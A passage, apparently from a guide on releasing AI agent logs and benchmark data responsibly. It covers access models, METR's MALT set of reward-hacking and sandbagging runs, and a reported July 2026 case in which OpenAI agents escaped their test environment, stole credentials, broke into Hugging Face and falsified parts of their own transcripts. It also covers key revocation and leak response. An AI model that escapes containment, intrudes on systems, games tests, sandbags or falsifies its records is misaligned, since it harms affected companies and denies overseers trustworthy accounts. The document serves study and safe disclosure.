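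These people need different material. The shop needs the exact requests within days, but only from runs on its own site. The researcher can wait longer and doesn't need the shop's name, but needs the agent's reasoning from many runs, including some in which it stopped. An auditor of the published score mainly needs to know that no runs are missing. A group that can only publish a file or withhold it will not meet most of these needs.

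### Five forms of access

| Form of access | What an outsider can check | Cost to the owner | Delay | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derived data only, such as grades and labels | Totals and figures, but not whether a label fits its run | Low | None | Low, if the data identifies nobody |
| Click-through gating, where anyone who accepts the conditions gets the files | Everything in the files | Low | Minutes | High |
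| Approval on request | Everything in the files | Someone has to assess each request | Days or weeks | Rises with each approval |
| Role-based release, where different people get different versions | Whatever their role allows | Several versions to prepare and review | Often weeks | Depends on who gets the fullest version |
| Supervised reading on the owner's premises | The original records, as far as the owner supplies them | Staff time, space and computing | Weeks | Low, because the files stay put |

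The risk of a leak depends heavily on the number of recipients. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking a copy within a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 recipients (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 87% with 200. Putting a different canary string in each copy may help the owner trace a leak but can't reverse it.

Click-through gating suits material that would do little harm if made public, such as logs from a mock shop that the group wants to keep out of training data. It gives little protection to a working bypass or a real customer's records.

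**Derived data.** In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) developed a way to trace a harmful agent to the account that runs it. An investigator plants distinctive content where the agent will read it, and the model's provider searches its logs for that content. Some of the team's logs from hacking exercises contained personal information that they couldn't anonymise without distorting the data. They withheld every conversation log in that dataset but published each run's metadata, outcome and detector output.

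Outside researchers can reproduce the work at three levels. They can redraw every figure and table from the stored outputs on a laptop, in under a minute for each of the three settings tested. With a graphics card, they can apply the trained detectors to the published material and rerun the hacking agent. If they also have paid access to OpenAI's models, they can regenerate the data and repeat the whole study.

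This release is better than GapLeak's because readers can find mistakes in the calculations, whereas GapLeak withheld the values behind its success rates. Readers still can't open a withheld log to see whether the detector missed something. Testing the detector on new runs would show how well it works on those runs, but not whether the results it recorded for the old ones are correct.

Only a small number of the logs contained personal information, so the team could have published the rest and listed each withheld log in a table. This would have given outsiders more to check, with little added risk, although withholding the whole set does avoid any suspicion that the team hid only the unflattering logs.

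**Role-based release.** In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built practice networks where an agent must break into several computers in turn, and collected 5,541 complete trajectories. In 1,148 of them, the agent had a guide to each attack and always succeeded, so these logs are working demonstrations of attacks, although only on publicly known flaws.

Jiang and colleagues separate the material by role. One part contains descriptions of the environments and evaluation metadata, without the grader's secrets. Attack materials, guides and raw trajectories must go through a security review, after which the team may redact or withhold them. They call this a "controlled, research-only policy".

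The separation makes sense because someone who wants to test a new agent needs the practice network but not another agent's attack log. The reviewers could also treat logs differently by outcome. In about 30% of the trajectories, the agent reached none of its objectives, and many of those logs probably reveal less than the log of a complete attack.

Jiang and colleagues argue that their published schemas, algorithms and accounting rules support their overall figures. Readers can see from these how the team counted, but can't repeat the count without the outcome of each run. The paper's section on release controls also lists no reviewer, grounds for refusal or deadline, so a researcher who wants the logs can't tell from it whether a request is worth making.

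In the lamp group's case, benchmark users could get the mock shop and its tasks. Researchers who apply could get step 4 without the working requests. They could also see the agent's reasoning in that step, unless it explains the method. The real shop's security staff should get the complete step, and Anna Berg should get the record of her own account.

### MALT, a shared set of misbehaving runs

In October 2025 METR released MALT, a collection of agent runs labelled for behaviour that can spoil a test result. The two main kinds are reward hacking, in which an agent gets round a task's constraints to score well, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately underperforms. METR had begun using models to look for such behaviour in its own tests but had no labelled runs to check whether these monitors worked.

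| Kind of run | Number |
|---|---|
| Unprompted, with a behaviour of concern | 171 |
| Prompted to misbehave | 1,505 |
| Benign, checked by a person | 1,014 |
| Presumed benign, not checked by a person | 8,229 |
| Total | 10,919 |

The runs cover 403 tasks and 21 models. METR found the unprompted cases through odd scores, keyword searches and automated classification, and a person reviewed each case of reward hacking before it was included. Unprompted sandbagging was much harder to find, so METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks or hold back answers.

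The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, which would have made the runs too easy to spot. METR had another model remove the mentions. It also put all the other reasoning through the same process so that the editing wouldn't reveal which runs were prompted. Staff checked 100 runs and found no wrong edits, but that result would still be likely if 1% or 2% of the edits were wrong. The published reasoning is therefore suitable for testing monitors, but it isn't an unedited record of how the models reasoned.

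METR expects about 6% of the unchecked runs, or roughly 490, to have the wrong label, which is almost three times the number of unprompted cases. Users who treat every unchecked run as benign will therefore count some of a monitor's correct warnings as false alarms. METR reported its own monitor results only on the runs that people had checked.

On those runs, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad cases while wrongly flagging 5% of the benign ones. In 1,000 runs with ten bad ones, such a monitor would find eight or nine of them and raise about 50 false alarms, so someone would still have to read the logs.

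METR let anyone download the runs on tasks that were already public, which came to 7,179 runs covering 169 tasks and 18 models. It withheld the other 3,740, about a third, to keep unpublished tasks out of training data and to have some runs that nobody outside METR had seen. Researchers who would benefit from the full dataset were invited to email METR. This is a good rule for a split release because it doesn't depend on how well a model behaved, so METR couldn't pick flattering runs.

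METR warns that MALT's labels don't show how common each behaviour is, because the team went looking for bad runs. It also notes that MALT has few natural examples, none of which show severe sandbagging, and that the prompted examples are often obvious. Monitors may therefore do worse on serious incidents than on MALT, so researchers have good reason to want the records of such incidents.

### The records of the Hugging Face intrusion

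In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. At first, each company had a different part of the record. Hugging Face could see what an intruder had done on its servers, and on 16 July it announced an attack by an unknown AI agent. OpenAI had its agents' instructions, reasoning and actions, but didn't yet know that they were the intruder.

According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their records on 20 July, after OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

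Chocron and colleagues use the case to show that an affected company and a model's provider each hold only half of the evidence. The split wasn't complete here, because Hugging Face had a clue in the server name, but the companies had to contact each other to confirm the link.

Outsiders soon asked OpenAI for more details. On 24 July, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works elsewhere, wanted a detailed transcript. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety research group Redwood Research, had posted a 13-point list of matters to explore. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

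Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces "so the entire research community can study what happened", as quoted in The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. He made the request on 25 July after meeting OpenAI executives, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence.

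Ticong (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*, argued that researchers could study the agents' behaviour without live passwords or usable attack instructions. That is possible with a short excerpt but much harder with the full record. The most relevant transcripts numbered about 1,300, and many were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. Even at one million tokens each, they would total 1.3 billion tokens, and the agents that produced them had spent days collecting other people's credentials. A quick public release would almost certainly have exposed some of those credentials.

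OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, is 37 pages long and almost all text. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that it omitted the prompt given to the agents and contained no code and none of the real messages that the agents had left for each other. Hugging Face's account of 29 July was a few pages shorter but included code and evidence from its systems, even though OpenAI had the fuller record.

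### Six days on OpenAI's premises

On the same day, three outside researchers published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a 91-page account based on the agents' logs. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is the Redwood scientist who had posted the list. The account describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. The three also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

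The agreement covered seven questions about which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned. It excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's investigation. The reviewers therefore can't confirm OpenAI's technical report, which they didn't see before publication.

The records they received became much more complete from one visit to the next.

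| Visit | Transcripts available | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 25–30% of the activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Just over 90% of the agents' activity on their message board |

The reviewers could estimate coverage because the agents had left messages for each other on a shared board, and OpenAI supplied a copy of it. The reviewers drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. On the second visit, 15 of the messages concerned the attack, and the reviewers could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI later traced six, then repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced 25%.

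After the third delivery, the reviewers drew a new sample of 100 messages. They found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely author for six more. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That claim is slightly stronger than the sample supports, because with one author missing in 100, the true share could be as low as about 95%. They gave a lower figure for recorded activity, just over 90%, to allow for transcripts that end early or have gaps.

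The reviewers learned only on their third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. They found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the cases they saw were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Even an unredacted log may therefore be wrong, so the affected company's server records are valuable for checking it.

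The reviewers had to rely on OpenAI for some facts they couldn't check. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the reviewers saw no sign of redaction. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems or question the main model, which the company had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. They saw one transcript from before 6 July and relied on OpenAI's assurance that the days after it contained no critical steps.

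Wijk and colleagues also had too much text to read, so they used agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the reviewers didn't notice for some time. The same model had taken part in the intrusion, and the reviewers say they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI thus supplied the workplace, the records and the main tool for reading them. Running another developer's downloadable model on site would have removed the reliance on OpenAI's model, although that model would make mistakes too.

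Supervised reading makes later corrections difficult. After returning to their own desks, the reviewers could no longer check the logs. They admit that they lost track of which agent wrote one of the passages they quote, and that they don't know whether another agent ran an experiment it had discussed.

### What the redaction statement covers

OpenAI agreed at the start that the reviewers could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from their account. The reviewers state at the top of the account that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

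Reviewers who have seen deleted text can tell readers whether it mattered. If OpenAI had insisted on removing something important and refused to let the reviewers describe it, the reviewers could have said so in their statement. The threat of an unfavorable statement gives the material's owner a reason to compromise.

According to a note in the text, OpenAI removed some context about how it trained and used the main model. The reviewers quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty to protect its intellectual property. The reviewers paraphrased others in curly brackets so readers can tell the paraphrases from the agents' own words.

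The redaction statement covers deletions, but it can't cover records the reviewers never received, and it doesn't cover changes in wording. OpenAI commented on the drafts' structure, emphasis and tone, and the reviewers made changes in response. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting reviewers in. These concerns influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. The admission is useful because readers could not have learned about that influence from the redaction statement.

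| Outsider | Records available | Could verify | Had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own logs and whatever OpenAI shared privately | What the intruder did on its systems, and that the stolen credentials matched | What the agents were told and how they reasoned, unless OpenAI shared it |
| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board | How the agents reasoned and cooperated, and how complete the transcripts were | That OpenAI had removed nothing from the transcripts |
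| Public readers | The published accounts | Whether the accounts agree with one another | Almost everything in the unpublished logs |

OpenAI also engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. This adds some assurance, but a sentence in OpenAI's own report is weaker evidence than an account in which the reviewers explain their methods and doubts.

### Objections to access that the owner controls

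**Selective disclosure.** An owner who chooses the records can influence what reviewers find, even without bad intent. OpenAI had picked the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which is a sensible way to find an attack but left out most of the related activity. The final set came from a simple search for any agent that had used the message board, so the reviewers knew exactly how OpenAI had chosen it.

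Many groups won't have a message board to test against. The lamp group's results table lists all 200 runs, so the group could instead let the reviewer ask for the logs of any 40. If the group has mislabelled ten runs, a random choice of 40 has about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. The group should publish hashes of the logs beforehand, so that it can't change a log after learning which ones the reviewer wants.

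The review depended on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI set the dates under review, had one of the seven questions added and could have ended the work after the first visit. On 3 August the reviewers proposed a much wider set of records, but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to have them continue without it because assembling the records would take substantial extra time. Less than two weeks later, after a second draft had warned that the reviewers might be missing important events, OpenAI provided a nearly complete set. The warning may have helped, but OpenAI had no obligation to respond to it.

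Some access is probably better than none, and harsh treatment would probably discourage the next company from granting any, as defenders of these arrangements usually argue. The three visits produced findings that outsiders could not have checked from OpenAI's own report. But the risk of losing access also gives reviewers who hope to be invited back a reason to be gentle. Owners can reduce this problem by naming the reviewers, listing the records they will receive and promising not to block publication, all before anything goes wrong. An owner could still break such a promise, but the breach would be public.

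Delangue had asked for traces that the entire research community could study, but only three people got to read them. Supervised reading is expensive and every extra reader adds some risk, which justifies limiting the number of places but not giving them only to people the owner already knows. An owner could invite applications, let other researchers submit questions for the reviewers to answer, or bring in a second team to repeat part of the work. Publishing a table of runs and labels would also help people who aren't given access.

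The affected party shouldn't have to compete for one of those places. As Ticong points out, a company that lacks the operator's records may have to replace credentials or rebuild systems based on incomplete evidence. The lamp group should send the shop the full record of step 4 privately and straight away, before deciding what researchers may see.

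## Checking the package and responding to a leak

The lamp group has now decided what to publish, what to share privately and what to keep. It has cleaned everything it plans to publish, but any of its searches may have missed something. Before uploading, it should make five final checks, in this order:

1. Revoke every credential used in the study.
2. Rebuild the package from a list of permitted files.
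3. Scan the finished files.
4. Ask someone outside the project to read a random sample.
5. Reproduce the main results table from the package alone.

### From revocation to a finished package

The group should revoke credentials first, because a revoked key does little harm if the later checks miss it. It should cancel its model keys, change the password on every account the agents used and end every login session, even if it believes it has already removed these credentials from the files.

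Leaked keys tend to keep working until someone cancels them. Truffle Security, the vendor of the TruffleHog scanner, reports in *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* that it re-tested 10,616 leaked Amazon cloud keys in August 2026. All of them had worked when the company first found them, and 88% still did.

The group should also confirm that its old keys fail. Hugging Face suggests running TruffleHog again after replacing a key, to see whether the old one is now labeled "unverified". That label can also mean that the provider's server was down during the test, so it is worth repeating the test on another day.

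The build script should copy only the files and settings on an allow-list, which names everything permitted in the package. Copying every setting can expose private keys. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites for keys to 14 services and found 1,748 that worked. Some site owners explained that their build software had copied all their settings into the public files, including private ones that the page never used.

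A website that displays the trajectories needs the same separation. In a security update of 31 August, METR (2026) disclosed that a bug in its public transcript viewer could have given visitors access to unpublished evaluation data. METR had also accidentally put some output from sensitive models in the viewer's database. An outside security researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that anyone had used it to access private data. METR now runs its public applications separately from its internal systems. The lamp group can get much the same protection by building its viewer only from the released package.

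The group should unpack and scan the finished archive, because a build can add secrets that the source files don't contain. In Demir and colleagues' study, 62% of the exposures in JavaScript files were in bundles, which build software assembles from many smaller files. About a third of all the exposed keys were encoded.

Reviewers need time to rule out false alarms. Roughly 2 million strings matched the study's patterns for keys, but fewer than 0.1% of them proved to be working keys. One very broad pattern for GitHub tokens caused nearly all the false matches.

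The hosting site's own checks are no substitute for this scan. Hugging Face scans each upload and emails the user about any key that works, but by then strangers can already download the file if the repository is public. Uploading to a private repository first gives the group time to see the warning. GitHub blocks uploads that contain certain kinds of key. According to Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026), the block roughly halves the rate at which those kinds reach public code. But 51.8% of the working credentials the company found in public repositories were of kinds that GitHub's default settings don't block.

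After the outsider has read the sample, someone without access to the group's drives or accounts should download the package to a clean computer, follow the instructions and try to reproduce the paper's main table. If the scores differ from the paper's, the cleaning may have changed something that the grader reads. If the program stops because a file is missing, the allow-list is incomplete. The group has to rebuild and rescan the package after every repair. It should then record a hash of the final version so that it can confirm that the files it uploads are the ones it checked.

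### What a clean sample of 300 shows

Suppose the lamp group has tested 25 agents on 200 tasks each, which makes 5,000 trajectories. An outsider reads 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds no leak. If a share *p* of all the trajectories contains a leak, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01.

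The bound is therefore about 1%, or 50 of the 5,000 trajectories. If more than 50 contained a leak, a sample of 300 would be clean less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of trajectories read gives nearly the same answer.

This assumes that the reader notices every leak. If readers notice only 80%, the formula becomes

(1 − 0.8*p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0125,

which raises the bound to about 1.25%, or roughly 62 trajectories.

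The group can estimate the 80% by planting fake leaks in the copy that the outsider reads, but a small test gives only a rough estimate. If the outsider finds 16 of 20 fakes, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 56%, and the bound would then be about 88 trajectories.

Even 50 leaks would be far too many, because a single working key can cause serious damage. Lowering the bound to five trajectories would mean reading about 2,250 of the 5,000 and finding no leaks, with none overlooked. A sample of 300 is better at revealing a fault in the cleaning process. If a broken script left names in 2% of the trajectories, a reader who notices 80% of leaks would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one in that sample.

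If the outsider finds a leak, the group should look for its cause, correct every file that the cause affected and draw a new sample. Correcting only the trajectory with the leak would leave the other affected files uncorrected.

This arithmetic can't bound the rate of leaks that readers never notice, however many trajectories they read. If readers notice only 1% of some kind of leak, a clean sample of 300 trajectories gives an upper bound of about 99% on the share of trajectories that contain it.

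Encrypted reasoning blocks are the clearest case of content that a reader can't check. In one session that Panfilov and colleagues examined, a user had pasted an API key into the chat, and the hidden reasoning repeated it. If a publisher replaced the key only in the visible text, the encrypted block would still contain it, and someone reading the cleaned log couldn't tell. Text in an image file's metadata is a milder example, because software can extract it even though a person looking at the picture won't notice it. The group should therefore delete anything nobody can read and decode anything software can extract before the outsider starts.

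An outsider may also fail to recognise a confidential name, such as "Project Heron" for a client's unreleased product. The group can supply a list of such names, but using one makes it easier to overlook names that aren't on it.

### A model redaction manifest

Suppose the group's paper reports how often the agents completed their tasks and how often they bypassed a rule. A redaction manifest for this invented release could look like this:

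| Removed or replaced | Count | Reason | Effect on completion rate | Effect on bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords and keys, replaced with placeholders | 38 values in 4,120 runs | Gave access to accounts; all revoked | None | None |
| Browser profiles, withheld | 5,000 files | Contain login sessions | None; a script creates new ones | None |
| Customer names and addresses, replaced with invented ones | 212 values in 1,340 runs | Identify people | None; all grades unchanged after replacement | None |
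| Encrypted reasoning blocks, deleted | 61,400 blocks in 3,000 runs | Nobody could check the contents | None | None; reviewers did not use them |
| Steps that show a bypass, withheld | 143 steps in 96 runs | Could be repeated on a live shop | Readers can recompute the rate but can't re-grade these 96 runs | Readers must trust the labels of these 96 runs |

Readers most need the last row. It applies to fewer than 2% of the runs, but these include every run that the group labelled as a bypass and partly withheld, so a labelling mistake could change the paper's second result. The reason codes for those runs belong in the results table.

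Most rows give both the number of items and the number of runs, because either figure alone can mislead. For example, *WildCode Revisited* (2025), a study of people's coding conversations with chatbots, reports 84 conversations in which users had supplied real secrets, but only 34 different keys, because some people had pasted the same key repeatedly.

A manifest should give totals but not exact positions, because if an uncleaned copy ever gets out, anyone with the line numbers could use them to find the passwords immediately.

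### Working keys in public datasets

The best evidence of what happens when publishers skip these checks comes from Truffle Security, a company that sells scanning. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey describes the company's 2026 search of the public datasets on Hugging Face. The company copied about 815,000 dataset repositories, including every branch, and converted tables, archives and program files into text. It then ran TruffleHog on 187 million files and checked with each provider whether the keys it found still worked. The process ran without errors on about 670,000 repositories.

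The search found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets, fewer than 1% of the total. Most of the credentials belonged to third parties. They had already leaked in public code or on web pages, and the datasets' publishers had collected them with the rest of the data.

Ayrey reports that, of the Hugging Face access tokens the company could trace, about 700 had come from elsewhere and the people who published the dataset had leaked 63, often in a notebook, cache file or backup. An allow-list is a direct remedy for such leaks by publishers.

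Copying made the problem much worse, because 44% of the credentials appeared in more than one dataset. One key appeared in 1,131 datasets. A person had pasted it into a chatbot conversation that became part of a collection called WildChat, which other publishers reused.

This count is stricter than most because it includes only keys that a provider accepted, although a scanner vendor gains from alarming numbers. It is less useful for estimating the likely damage, since many of the database logins seemed to belong to tutorials and side projects, and half of the MongoDB databases measured were no larger than 2.8 megabytes. Demir and colleagues also criticise an earlier scan by the company for not separating private keys from those that are safe to publish, and some of the 221,303 may be safe to publish too. But the search missed any secrets in the repositories that failed, and any that TruffleHog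 doesn't recognise.

The figures don't measure how often agent trajectories leak keys, because so many of the credentials came from scraped code and web pages. Chat logs are the closest comparison, since they also record what people paste into a conversation.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is one such collection, with a million conversations from a free website that required no registration. The researchers tried to remove conversations with personal information and otherwise left the text unchanged. One user had pasted in code containing an Amazon cloud key tied to a Brazilian lending company. According to Ayrey, the key still worked and had been mirrored about 18 times in other datasets. A filter for names and email addresses is not designed to detect such a key.

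Restrictions on the dataset did little to prevent this. Zheng and colleagues describe it as publicly available, but users have to accept a licence. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) used the Hugging Face copy under that licence and redistributed no raw conversations. *Value Portrait* (2025) says the terms prohibit copying the data or passing it to third parties, but the mirrors still appeared.

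*Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) recommends setting terms of use only where there is a clear way to enforce them. That seems too strict for sensitive logs, because even a weak licence gives the publisher grounds for asking someone to take down a copy. But the publisher can't tell from a licence who has the data. Approving each user would at least give it a list of people to contact after a leak.

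### Revoke first, then remove

Suppose a reader writes to the lamp group a week after the release to report that the command output of several runs contains a key to a colleague's cloud storage. Nobody knew the key was there, and nobody had revoked it.

The group should cancel a leaked key before anyone edits the dataset. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* recommends the same order and adds that revoking a secret may be enough to solve the problem. If the key belongs to a stranger, the group can't cancel it and should tell both the owner and the company that issued it. Telling the issuer matters most when the owner is unknown, such as when the key came from a visitor to a chatbot website that has no user accounts.

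Many people remove an exposed key before revoking it, which is the wrong order. Demir and colleagues emailed the owners of the affected websites, asking them to remove and revoke the keys. Within 14 days, the number of exposed keys had fallen by 50%, but the number that still worked had fallen by only 26%. After about six months, more of the keys had stopped working, but the number on display had risen again, probably because some owners had put them back by accident. Of the 53 owners who acknowledged the email, 39 hadn't known about the exposure.

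The colleague should then check the provider's records for any use of the key since the release. Such use can easily go unnoticed, as METR learned in March 2026 after one of its keys was stolen. The key was exposed through a researcher's personal server rather than a published trajectory. A software fault had switched off the server's login requirement, and an attacker got an agent on the server to reveal the key. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

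METR gives several reasons for the delay. Its tests often use large amounts of computing and produce odd errors, so heavy use didn't stand out. Not every user could see on its usage dashboard which requests had been refused for exceeding a limit, and the key had no spending cap. A benchmark group that runs thousands of tests could easily be in the same position, so it should set a cap or an alert on each key when it creates the key. METR's response is a useful model. METR saved a copy of the server for investigation, replaced every credential on it instead of only the one known to be stolen, and informed the AI company.

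The group should make the dataset private while it prepares a new version. Deleting a file leaves it in the version history, and deleting the whole repository leaves any copies that others have made, as The Turing Way's *What do you do if you inadvertently expose sensitive data on GitHub?* explains.

GitHub warns that after an owner rewrites a repository's history, people with an older copy can compare it with the new one and quickly find what the owner removed. A colleague who uploads from an old copy can also put the secret back. Neither does harm if the owner has already revoked the key.

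The group should tell the key's owner, the provider, the hosting site and anyone whose data the key could expose. If personal data leaked, a group covered by the GDPR normally has 72 hours after discovering the breach to inform the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

To trace copies, the group can search hosting sites for the dataset's name, its canary string and distinctive harmless lines near the secret. It shouldn't type the secret into a search engine, since that creates another record of it. Gated releases are easier to trace because the group knows who received a copy. The group should ask each holder to delete the old version, and should keep a list of those who don't reply.

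**The group should publish a correction** so readers know which version had the fault and whether any result has changed. For the storage key, this notice would be enough: "Version 1.1 replaces version 1.0, which contained a cloud storage key. The owner revoked the key on 3 March. All scores are unchanged. Please delete version 1.0." The group should run the final checks again before uploading version 1.1, and add the removal to the manifest.

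### Why personal data can't be revoked

Once Anna Berg changes her password, the server rejects the old one, so it is useless in every copy of the dataset, including copies that the group will never find. Her address and past orders can't be revoked this way, because they are facts about her that a stranger can use without a server accepting them.

| Leaked material | What makes existing copies harmless | Who can do it |
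|---|---|---|
| Password or API key | Revoking it | The account's owner or the provider |
| Session cookie | Ending the session on the server | The website |
| Method of bypassing a rule | Repairing the flaw | The website |
| Answer key | Writing new tasks | The benchmark's designers |
| Name, address or past orders | Nothing | Nobody |

Anna Berg can't change what she bought last year or what she told an agent about her health, although she can get a new phone number and in an extreme case could move house.

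WildChat shows how little a correction after release can achieve. Its creators had used software to remove names and similar details, but *Trust No Bot* (2024) found deeply personal disclosures in the published conversations and reported them to the maintainers before the paper came out. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), the creators then took steps to remove more. Cleaning the original does not change the copies people have already made, and there may be many, since the key spread from WildChat to more than a thousand datasets. Warning affected users individually would also have been hard, because people could use the chatbots without an account.

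To respond to leaked personal data, the lamp group should therefore take the dataset down immediately, then ask anyone who has a copy to delete it and tell Anna Berg exactly which details were public and for how long. She can then watch for callers who know about her desk lamp order and pretend to be from the shop.
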